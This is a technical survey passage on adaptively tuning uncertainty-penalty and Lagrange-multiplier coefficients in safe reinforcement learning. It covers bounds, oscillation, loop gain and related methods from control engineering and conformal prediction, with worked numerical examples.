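The hardest condition for an uncertainty penalty to meet is the existence of κ_safe. Lekeufack and colleagues warn that a safe decision may not exist and that finding one requires knowledge of the particular problem. There may be no safe value of κ, since a very large κ can steer the planner towards a worse plan, as in the riverside path example. When no plan is feasible in the model, CAP's sampling planner may return a plan with any cost.

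A designer who knows one safe policy can create a safe setting by making the agent switch to that policy whenever κ passes a chosen value, say 5. Then κ_safe is 5 by construction, and the designer can calculate the bound before training starts. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest a similar fallback for planners that maximise predicted reward under a limit on predicted loss. The fallback does not improve the penalty, and if the penalty never works, the agent will use the safe policy much of the time.

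The definition also has to hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, which is rarely possible when costs are random. Suppose a cautious κ gives an expected cost of 8 with a standard deviation of 5, against a limit of 10. If costs are normally distributed, a single episode exceeds the limit about 34% of the time, and the average of 25 episodes does so about 2% of the time. No choice of K rules this out, so the theorem's exact constants no longer apply. The long-run average cost still comes down to the limit, because above κ_safe the coefficient falls by 0.1 per episode on average when α = 0.05, and unlucky episodes typically raise it only about 0.3 above κ_safe.

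Changing the update rule can also invalidate the bound. In the earlier HalfCheetah example, Adam left κ at 0 throughout 20 episodes that each exceeded the limit by 8, for a total excess of 160. Under the plain update, κ could have started and ended at the same value only if there were no net excess. If κ stays away from zero and the errors remain similar in size, Adam's steps add up to roughly a constant times the total error, so the average should still approach the limit, although this argument is approximate and doesn't give a bound.

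A leaky sum causes a permanent error. Suppose the designer multiplies κ by 0.99 before each update so that old errors fade, and the task requires a κ of 2. The leak then removes 0.02 per episode, and with α = 0.05, the cost has to stay 0.4 above the limit to replace that amount.

Even with the plain update, the bound applies to realised costs rather than expected ones, though their averages are close over many episodes. With a standard deviation of 5, the average of 1,000 realised costs is typically within 0.16 of the average expected cost of the policies that produced them. But the expected cost of the last policy can be far from this average. In the example with two routes, stopping after an even number of episodes leaves κ at 1, so the robot's next route is the one that costs 20. A designer who picks one of the past policies at random gets an expected cost equal to the average.

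The bound also depends on how much an episode can cost. If the maximum is M instead of 1, the K in the theorem becomes KM. With 1,000 steps that each cost at most 1, a κ_safe of 2 and the same α = 0.05, the bound on the average excess after 1,000 episodes is 1.04 instead of 0.041, and nearly all of it allows for a single very high-cost episode.

A limit of zero, as in car racing, is a special case in which the three meanings of convergence coincide. Costs can't be negative, so no episode can offset another, and under the plain update the total cost of training is exactly (κ_end − κ_start)/α. If κ stays bounded, this total is finite however long training lasts. Each skid adds at least 1 to the total cost, so the car can skid only a finite number of times, and κ stops changing after the last skid. The car in the experiments of Ma and colleagues was still skidding at the end of training, so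 it had not reached that point.

### Safety margins in control engineering

Control engineers were adjusting safety margins from observed violations about a decade before CAP. They usually do this in model predictive control, which means replanning at every step with a model. To allow for disturbances, the controller plans with a tighter constraint than the real one. The requirement often limits the share of time steps that have violations, so violations are counted by time step instead of by episode.

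*Adaptively Constrained Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Closed-Loop Constraint Satisfaction* (Oldewurtel, Sturzenegger and colleagues, 2013) starts with a cautious margin and rescales it after every step. The margin is multiplied by 1 + (Y − a)/g, where Y is the share of violations so far, a is the permitted share, and g is a constant that controls how fast the margin changes. With a = 0.1, Y = 0.15 and g = 0.7, the margin grows by about 7%.

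A test of the adjustment used a simulated building whose heating had to keep a room above 21 °C for 90% of the time with as little energy as possible. The violation rate approached the permitted 10% within a few days. When the minimum temperature was lower at night, however, the violation rate early in the month rose to more than one and a half times the permitted rate. The room easily stayed above the lower minimum, so the nights counted as successes and reduced the margin for the following day. Updating the margin only when the constraint was restricting the heating greatly reduced the excess violations.

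CAP has the same weakness, since the slow early episodes of a HalfCheetah agent that can't yet run also lower κ. A designer could skip the update when a plan's penalised cost and its real cost are both well below the limit. This skips only reductions in κ, so it preserves the bound on average cost.

Oldewurtel and colleagues prove that the expected distance between Y and a does not increase from one step to the next, except when Y is in a narrow band around a. The proof assumes that the controller can set the probability of violation to any value at every step. They argue that Y therefore converges to a, but say they do not prove this rigorously.

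Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues get a stronger result in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2012) by treating the permitted violations as a budget. Suppose 20% of steps may be violations and there have been 2 in the first 12 steps. The allowance after the next step is 13 × 0.2 = 2.6, so the controller may accept a 60% chance of a violation on that step. If there have already been 3, the controller is over budget and accepts at most a 20% chance. Korda and colleagues prove that whenever the average is over the limit, it returns to the limit with probability 1. A stricter version keeps the average within the limit at every step, for every possible disturbance.

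In a simulated run of 1,000 steps, the two versions violated the constraint on 19.9% and 19.2% of steps. A controller that kept the probability of violation below 20% at each step violated it on 2.7% of steps, and its operating cost was about 50% higher than the first version's. A limit on the average lowers operating cost by letting the controller violate the constraint as often as the limit allows. That suits room temperature, where a cold hour after several warm ones does little harm, but it makes less sense for collisions.

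These guarantees also require much more information than is available in CAP. Korda and colleagues assume an exact linear model, known bounds on the disturbances, and a set of states that the controller can always stay inside, none of which an agent has while it is still learning its model.

Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023), in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, object that the method of Oldewurtel and colleagues needs a degree of control that real systems often lack, and that it may converge slowly because it responds to the violation rate over all past steps. After 1,000 steps, one more violation changes that rate by at most 0.001. They instead record whether the constraint held under each margin tried so far, fit a Gaussian process to these results, and choose the smallest margin that the fitted curve predicts to be safe enough. With enough data, the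 chosen margin has a high probability of meeting the requirement to within an arbitrarily small error.

The same approach could use all past episodes to estimate how true cost depends on κ, whereas CAP keeps only a running sum. It would not need cost to fall steadily as κ rises. But Capone and colleagues assume that the system behaves the same way whenever it uses the same margin, and that it settles down without cycling. In CAP, the model changes after every episode, so the cost at a given κ changes too. Capone and colleagues' algorithm also tries random margins at regular intervals, and some of these may be unsafe.

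### Adaptive conformal methods

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop conformal prediction's requirement of exchangeable cases by adjusting the width of a prediction interval after every case. If the interval should miss the true value 10% of the time, their method keeps a nominal miss rate q, which starts at 0.1, and updates it by

q ← q + α(0.1 − miss)

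where miss is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. A lower q gives a wider interval. With the step size of 0.005 that they use, a miss lowers q by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

This is the same running sum as in CAP, and adding up the updates gives the same kind of bound. After T cases, the actual miss rate differs from 10% by at most 0.905/(0.005T), which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. The bound needs no assumption about the data because q, unlike κ, has a setting that is guaranteed to be safe. Once q falls below zero, the interval covers every possible value and can't miss.

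*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one, since it applies only to the average over the whole stream of cases. Even so, when Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive intervals kept close to 90% coverage over two-year windows for all of them. Intervals with a fixed q clearly failed for some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

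When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the right value of q then changed more over time. The same reasoning applies to κ. If u is proportional to the model's error, the κ that a task needs stays about the same while the model improves, and the update has little to correct. If u shrinks faster or more slowly than the error, the needed κ keeps changing and the update has to follow it.

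Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) brought the method into model-based safe learning in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*. Their agent learns the unknown part of a robot's dynamics over repeated episodes. At each step, a safety filter uses the learned model to compute a number that has to stay above zero, and requires it to exceed a margin. The margin is set from a quantile of the sizes of past errors in that number, and the adaptive update selects which quantile to use. The margin plays the role of κu, but the update responds to prediction errors, whereas CAP's responds to cost.

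In simulation, a mobile robot and a pendulum stayed safe in all 10 training runs of 50 episodes each, with three types of model. With the same filter but no margin, the robot hit an obstacle and the pendulum left its safe range. Zhou and colleagues state that each step is safe with probability at least 95%, but they take this from the theory for exchangeable data, and the adaptive method guarantees only a long-run frequency. In the robot's 300-step episodes, a frequency of 5% allows the error to exceed the margin on 15 steps, possibly all in a row.

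Conformal decision theory can also adjust this type of margin. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, add an adjustable term to the constraint that keeps a robot away from pedestrians. Their proof that a safe value exists assumes that the prediction errors are bounded and that the robot can always find an action that satisfies the tightened constraint. Their loss measures how much looser the robot's constraint is than the one it would use if it knew where people were going. A negative target therefore requires a constraint that is stricter than necessary.

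| Target loss | Average loss | Video frames with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.395 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.187 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 18 |
| No adjustment | – | 14 |

The average loss was within 0.014 of its target every time, as expected from the theorem. A bound on average loss is useful only to the extent that the loss tracks actual harm, and here collisions followed the target only loosely. The robot had none at a target of 0.2 but some at the stricter target of 0, partly because it did not exactly follow the speeds computed by the safety filter. Even with perfect predictions and no adjustment, it was in collision for 13 frames.

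### The step size

A larger α gives a tighter bound, so α should be as large as possible if the bound is the only consideration. When κ_safe = 2, κ starts at 0 and K = 1, the average excess after 1,000 episodes is at most 0.401 for α = 0.005, 0.041 for α = 0.05 and 0.003 for α = 1.

The bound on average cost does not restrict how far the costs of individual episodes vary around the limit. With α = 1, an episode that costs 0.5 more than the limit raises κ by 0.5, and one that costs 0.5 less lowers κ by the same amount, removing the added caution. An agent may then alternate between needlessly cautious plans and dangerous ones while its average cost remains acceptable. Gibbs and Candès warn of a similar oscillation between intervals that are too wide and too narrow.

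They also derive a bound that includes this effect. It limits the average squared difference between the chance of a miss at a given step and the target. In the simplest case, the bound is

D(1 + α)/α + α/2

where D is the average amount by which the ideal q changes from one step to the next. The first term is the price of reacting too slowly, and the second the price of overreacting to chance. If D is 0.0001, the best α is about 0.014, and the typical difference from the target is at most 0.12. With α = 0.001 this rises to 0.32, and with α = 0.1 to 0.23. The formula assumes a particular model of how the data changes and a fixed prediction rule, so it doesn't give the right α for a cost penalty. A designer would also need to know D, which in CAP depends on how quickly the model improves.

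In a second experiment by Huriot and Sibai, a robot that updated its margin every four video frames was in collision for 6 frames with a step size of 0.1 and 2 frames with a step size of 1, compared with 13 frames without adjustment. With step sizes above 1, the constraint sometimes became so strict that no action satisfied it, and the guarantee no longer applied.

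## Why an adjusted coefficient oscillates, drifts or runs away

The average cost can meet the limit while κ swings back and forth forever. Whether κ settles depends on the loop gain αg, where α is the step size and g is how much the true cost falls when κ rises by one.

### The loop gain

In the simplest case, g is the same for every κ and the costs are deterministic. If the error J − C in one episode is e, the update raises κ by αe. This lowers the next episode's cost by αge, so the next error is (1 − αg)e. The error shrinks without changing sign if αg is below 1, shrinks but changes sign every episode if αg is between 1 and 2, and grows if αg is above 2.

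A policy may also respond late, for example because the agent retrains it gradually or because J is an average that includes earlier episodes. If each change in κ takes effect one episode late, the next error is eₜ − αg·eₜ₋₁. The errors are then combinations of powers of the roots of z² − z + αg = 0. When αg is above 1/4, these roots are complex and the errors oscillate. The size of the oscillations is multiplied by √(αg) each episode, so they grow when αg exceeds 1.

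In an invented example, the true cost is 18 − 4κ and the limit is 10, so κ = 2 puts the cost exactly at the limit. The coefficient κ starts at 1.5, and the table gives J − C for six loop gains.

| Episode | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.2, one episode late | 0.5, one episode late | 1.2, one episode late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −2.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
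| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.88 | 1.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −3.46 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −2.80 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 4.15 | 0.88 | −0.50 | −2.32 |
| 6 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −4.98 | 0.64 | −0.50 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5.97 | 0.46 | −0.25 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −7.17 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 2.58 |

With a loop gain of 2.2, the swings stop growing in the ninth episode, when κ reaches zero and cannot fall further. From then on, the cost alternates between 18 and 0.4.

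Ma and colleagues' fixed-κ experiments give a rough estimate of g on HalfCheetah. The final cost fell by 18 between κ = 0 and 0.1, by 68 between 0.1 and 1, and by 106 between 1 and 10. Dividing by the change in κ gives a g of about 182, 76 and 12. These estimates come from separate runs, and a single agent may react differently when κ changes during training. If g is 76, the plain update diverges for any α above 0.026. Ma and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.1, which would give a loop gain of 7.6.

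Adam, which they used, avoids this by dividing each step by the typical size of past errors. If that size is 50, the loop gain is only 0.15. But Adam also uses a running average of the errors, which delays the response. If the divisor stays constant, κ starts to oscillate at a loop gain of 0.026, though up to a gain of 38 the swings shrink by about 5% per episode.

### What changes during training

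The loop gain falls as the model improves. If u is a standard deviation or a count-based term, four times as much data halves it, so each unit of κ adds half as much penalty. A step size that gives a loop gain of 1.6 after 25 visits to each state therefore gives a loop gain of 0.4 after 400 visits.

The required κ stays the same only if the model's error shrinks along with u. An error that all the models share does not shrink with u, so κ has to keep growing to cover it. Suppose the cost without a penalty is 2 above the limit, and each unit of κ lowers it by the plan's total u. If that total is 10/√t in episode t, κ has to grow like 0.2√t. With α = 0.05, the update raises κ fast enough that the excess falls to about 0.2 by episode 100 and 0.02 by episode 10,000. If u is a variance and its total falls like 10/t, κ has to grow by 0.2 per episode. The update would need a constant excess of 4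 to do that, but the excess is at most 2, so κ grows too slowly and the cost stays about 1.33 above the limit. The image-based term of Ma and colleagues is a variance, so a lasting shared error could have this effect there.

If the model becomes almost perfect, u approaches zero and κ has almost no effect on the plan. The update then accumulates random differences in cost between episodes. With α = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 5 in episode costs, κ typically moves 5 away from its starting value in 400 episodes, unless it reaches zero first. This is harmless until the agent enters unfamiliar states, where u is large again but κ may have drifted close to zero.

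κ can also fail to settle because the planner jumps between plans. Suppose a fast route costs 18, a slow one costs 4 and the limit is 10. At the value of κ where the planner switches routes, a tiny change in κ changes the cost by 14, so g is effectively infinite and no step size makes κ settle. The agent takes the fast route in about 43% of episodes whatever α is, and a smaller α only reduces the swings in κ.

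An agent that randomises can avoid the jump. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 3 for the slow route with no uncertainty, and a cost of 7 with a total u of 2 for the fast one. With κ = 6.17, the linear program's policy takes the fast route 43% of the time, which gives an expected true cost of 10. Each fast episode still has a true cost of 18. The cross-entropy planner can't mix routes because it returns a single action sequence.

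Random variation in episode costs also keeps κ moving when g is constant. If episode costs have a standard deviation of σ, the expected cost of the agent's policies varies around the limit with a standard deviation of σ√(αg/(2 − αg)). The table uses σ = 5.

| Loop gain | Episodes needed to halve an error | Standard deviation of the expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1.1 |
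| 0.5 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1 | less than 1 | 5.0 |

A designer therefore has to choose between a fast response and a steady one. Averaging the cost over several episodes reduces the noise but adds a delay. Even a small loop gain leaves about half of the policies with an expected cost above the limit, C, because the update steers the cost towards C from both sides. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that costs also oscillated around the threshold in other safe learning methods. With a loop gain of 0.1, roughly 98% of the policies would be feasible if the update used a target about 2.3 below the real limit.

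### A limit of zero

Under the plain update, κ can only rise when C = 0, as in the car-racing task. A designer who wants an agent never to crash still has good reason to choose that limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a zero limit expresses this requirement exactly when costs can't be negative, and that a positive limit permits some violations and adds an arbitrary level of acceptable risk.

Every chance skid therefore makes the agent permanently more cautious. Suppose one episode in ten has a skid with a cost of 2 that no κ could have prevented. With α = 0.01, κ rises by 0.002 per episode on average, so it takes 450 episodes to rise from 0.1 to 1 and about 5,000 to rise from 0.1 to 10. The car hardly learned to drive with κ fixed at either 1 or 10. Falling uncertainty offsets some of the increase in κ. If u falls like 1/t while κ grows like t, the penalty levels off.

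A limit below zero makes the problem worse, since even an episode with no cost then raises κ. *AutoCost* describes an experiment with limits of −0.1 and −1. Constrained policy optimization, which enforces the constraint at each policy update, came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but lost a lot of reward. The negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian, probably because its multiplier already rose whenever there was any cost.

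A small positive limit would let κ fall again, but it has the drawback that *SB-TRPO* objects to. A designer can partly avoid this drawback by keeping C = 0 in the planner's constraint and using a positive target only to update κ. With a target of 0.1 and α = 0.01, a skid with a cost of 2 raises κ by 0.019 and each clean episode lowers it by 0.001, so 19 clean episodes cancel one skid. The agent still looks for plans with no predicted skids, but the target determines how often it skids in the long run.

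### Accumulated error

A long series of violations can push κ far above the value the task needs. Suppose the limit is 10, α is 0.05, κ is 2, and a hazard appears that none of the models predict. For 50 episodes the cost is 30 whatever κ is, so κ rises to 52. The models then learn about the hazard, and κ = 2 would be enough again. If the cautious agent now has a cost of 4 per episode, κ falls by 0.3 each time and needs 167 episodes to return to 2. Meanwhile, the agent earns little reward and may collect little of the data that would reduce u.

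κ comes back down slowly because an episode's cost can exceed the limit by a large amount but can fall below it by at most C. The 50 violations add up to an excess of 1,000, so κ needs at least 100 episodes to come back down, even if they all have zero cost. With a limit of 1, the same excess would take at least 1,000 episodes to cancel.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, describe the same problem for the Lagrange multiplier λ. The sum of past errors grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. They replace the sum by a weighted average I and update it by

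I ← I + w(e − I)

where w is between 0 and 1. Old violations then fade, but the average leaves a permanent error, as the leaky sum for κ did. If λ is 0.5 times I and the task needs λ = 2, the cost has to stay 4 above the limit, whatever the value of w.

Their pseudocode also differs from the equation in that it clips e − I at zero, which, taken literally, would prevent the average from falling. The complete method had fewer violations during training than the methods they compared it with on two Safety Gym tasks. However, it also samples several actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated cost, so these results do not measure the effect of the weighted average alone.

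### When more penalty raises the true cost

So far g has been positive or zero. If g is negative, the update moves κ in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and an agent has two plans whose costs the model predicts correctly. Plan A has a cost of 0.3 and no uncertainty, and plan B has a cost of 0.05 and u = 0.1. When neither plan is feasible under the penalty, the planner takes the one with the lower penalised cost, as CAP's sampling planner does.

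| κ | Penalised cost of A | Penalised cost of B | Plan taken | True cost | Change in κ, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 | B, feasible | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | B, as the lesser cost | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | A, as the lesser cost | 0.3 | +0.2 |

The agent takes plan B, the safe plan, when κ is below 2.5, and κ then falls. If κ is above 2.5, the agent takes plan A and exceeds the limit, which raises κ further and makes plan B look even worse. Three unlucky episodes with a cost of 1 each would be enough to raise κ from 0 to 2.7. The uncertainty about plan B may then never shrink, even with more data, because the agent no longer tries that plan.

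A designer using the linear program would notice the problem, because the program has no solution once κ exceeds 0.5. The sampling planner always returns a plan, so its implementer has to check whether that plan satisfied the penalised constraint. If it did not, a violation is not evidence that κ is too small. Halving κ from 3 until a plan is feasible gives 0.375, at which the agent takes plan B again. This repair gives up the bound on average cost, but that bound is useless here because κ would otherwise grow without limit.

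When no plan is feasible, the planner could also ignore the penalty and minimise predicted cost alone. It would then always choose B in this example. In general, though, it would again favour plans whose costs the model underestimates, exactly when the agent has no plan with a safety margin.

### Remedies tested on Lagrange multipliers

The experiments on controlling these oscillations concern λ, and nobody appears to have repeated them for κ. In those experiments, the agent changes its policy in small gradient steps, so it responds gradually to a new λ.

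Stooke and colleagues show why this leads to oscillation, following an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) its reward with the sign reversed, and e(x) its excess cost J − C. With a dot for the rate of change during training, the two updates are

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇e and λ̇ = αe

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αe∇e = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²e

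This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, the policy converges to one that satisfies the constraint, but it may overshoot many times on the way. If the policy has a single parameter, with friction a and an excess cost of slope s, it oscillates when α exceeds a²/(4s²). For example, with a = 0.2, s = 1 and α = 0.25, the cost oscillates with a period of about 13 updates, and each swing is 28% as large as the previous one in the same direction.

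A proportional term changes the second update to λ̇ = αe + βė. This adds β∇e∇eᵀ to A, which can only increase the friction. In the example, β = 0.8 is just enough to stop the oscillation.

Stooke and colleagues tested this with simulated robots in Safety Gym. Without the proportional term, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. With a four-legged robot that had to reach goals under a cost limit of 50, a larger integral gain made the swings smaller and shorter but reduced the reward, apparently because λ jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation for integral gains above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high for integral gains below 0.1. In all four environments where they varied the gains, the proportional term also reduced the total excess cost during training for integral gains below 0.1. In another task, a derivative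 term that responds only to rising costs removed the remaining overshoot.

These results may not carry over to CAP, because its planner uses each new κ in full in the next episode, so there is no delay that calls for extra damping. In the simple loop from the beginning of this section, a proportional term of strength k leaves κ stable only if αg + 2kg is below 2. With αg = 1.5, the error shrinks by 50% per episode without the term and by only 8% with kg = 0.2. If the policy responds one episode late and αg = 0.5, the same term helps slightly, raising the rate from 29% to 33%. CAP's cost signal is also noisier, because it comes from a single episode, while Stooke and colleagues collected about 13,000 steps of data per update and smoothed the cost before using it in the proportional term.

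Their method for keeping the meaning of λ constant is easier to adapt. They rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, and learning was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. For κ, a designer could divide α by the current average of u, which would keep the loop gain steady as the uncertainty shrinks.

Momentum can have the opposite effect to a proportional term. According to *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024), momentum can raise the multiplier even after the constraint is satisfied, as Adam can do to κ in CAP.

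Later experiments found less benefit from proportional terms. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the plain update with a proportional-integral one, using ten runs per setting. λ often oscillated under the plain update. The proportional-integral update made λ steadier but did not consistently improve safety or task performance. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, neither update met the limit, nor did the best fixed λ.

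The choice of gains may explain much of this. The plain update used a step size of 0.035, while the second version used integral and proportional gains of 0.0001 each. At that integral gain, an excess cost of 25 would take 400 updates to raise λ by 1, in a run of about 1,750 updates. The proportional term adds only as much as one update of the integral, so it can provide almost no damping. The comparison is mainly between a fast and a slow integral controller, and provides little evidence about the much stronger proportional terms of Stooke and colleagues.

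In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates everything that disturbs a system as a single quantity and counteracts it. They also replace the limit C in the update with a reference that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually approaches C. If the cost starts at 60 and is not changing, the limit is 25 and the reference tightens at a rate of 0.1 per update, the reference is 51 after 10 updates and 39 after 20. Violations early in training therefore add less to the sum, which reduces the later overshoot.

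The table gives the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit, for two simulated tasks and four learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | CarPush: plain | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% | 71% | 72% | 68% |
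| TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Agents trained with the ADRC update spent the smallest share of training over the limit every time, but that share was still at least 29%, and some of the differences are small. The update also needs tuning. With PPO on RacecarGoal, changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the share from 20% to 70%.

If the reference is constant, the ADRC update contains only proportional, integral and derivative terms, so the disturbance estimate amounts to a particular choice of PID gains, which the algorithm adjusts during training. In a test with PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving reference and 54% without the part that sets the observer's gain, so both components seem to help.

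The moving reference could also keep κ from falling while a HalfCheetah agent is still too slow to break the limit. A reference that starts at the agent's early cost of about 53 and rises to the limit of 152 would leave κ nearly unchanged at first. But if the cost starts above the limit, this method raises κ too little for the real violations, so the bound on average cost no longer holds.

### Adjusting κ and λ together

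Wu and colleagues' objective, described in the first section, contains both coefficients, with λ multiplying the amount by which the penalised cost exceeds the limit. If a method adjusts both from the real error J − C, they always move in the same direction and, apart from clipping at zero, in a fixed ratio. Their loop gains add, so two updates with gains of 1.2 that would each settle on their own have a combined gain of 2.4 and diverge.

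Even if κ and λ settle, they may settle at a poor combination. Many pairs can bring the real cost to the limit, and the error J − C does not show which coefficient was wrong. In the delivery robot example, κ = 2 led to the main road, while λ = 1 without an uncertainty penalty led to the detour, which earned half as much. An agent that raises both coefficients after every violation may become cautious about all costs when it only needed to be cautious about uncertain ones.

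It is better to adjust λ from the penalised cost in the model and κ from the real cost. The agent can then update λ many times between real episodes without any danger. If λ has settled before each episode, κ again behaves like the simple loop. If λ changes only once per episode, it delays the effect of κ. Let G be the loop gain of λ alone, and H the loop gain that κ would have if λ settled at once. For small steps, the real error approximately follows

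ë + Gė + GHe = 0

This system also behaves like a weight on a spring, with G as the friction, and it oscillates when H exceeds G/4. With G = 0.4, κ's loop gain H can be as high as 0.1 without causing oscillation. With both gains at 0.4, the cost oscillates with a period of about 18 episodes.

The delay is longest when λ starts at zero, because κ then has no effect on the objective. The delivery robot's model predicts a cost of 21 for the shortcut with u = 5, against a limit of 25, so λ stays at zero until κ exceeds 0.8. The true cost of each trip is 30, and with α = 0.05, κ takes four trips to rise from 0 to 1. It is only then that λ begins to rise, and κ keeps growing while the robot continues to take the shortcut. Hou and colleagues avoid this interaction by keeping κ fixed.
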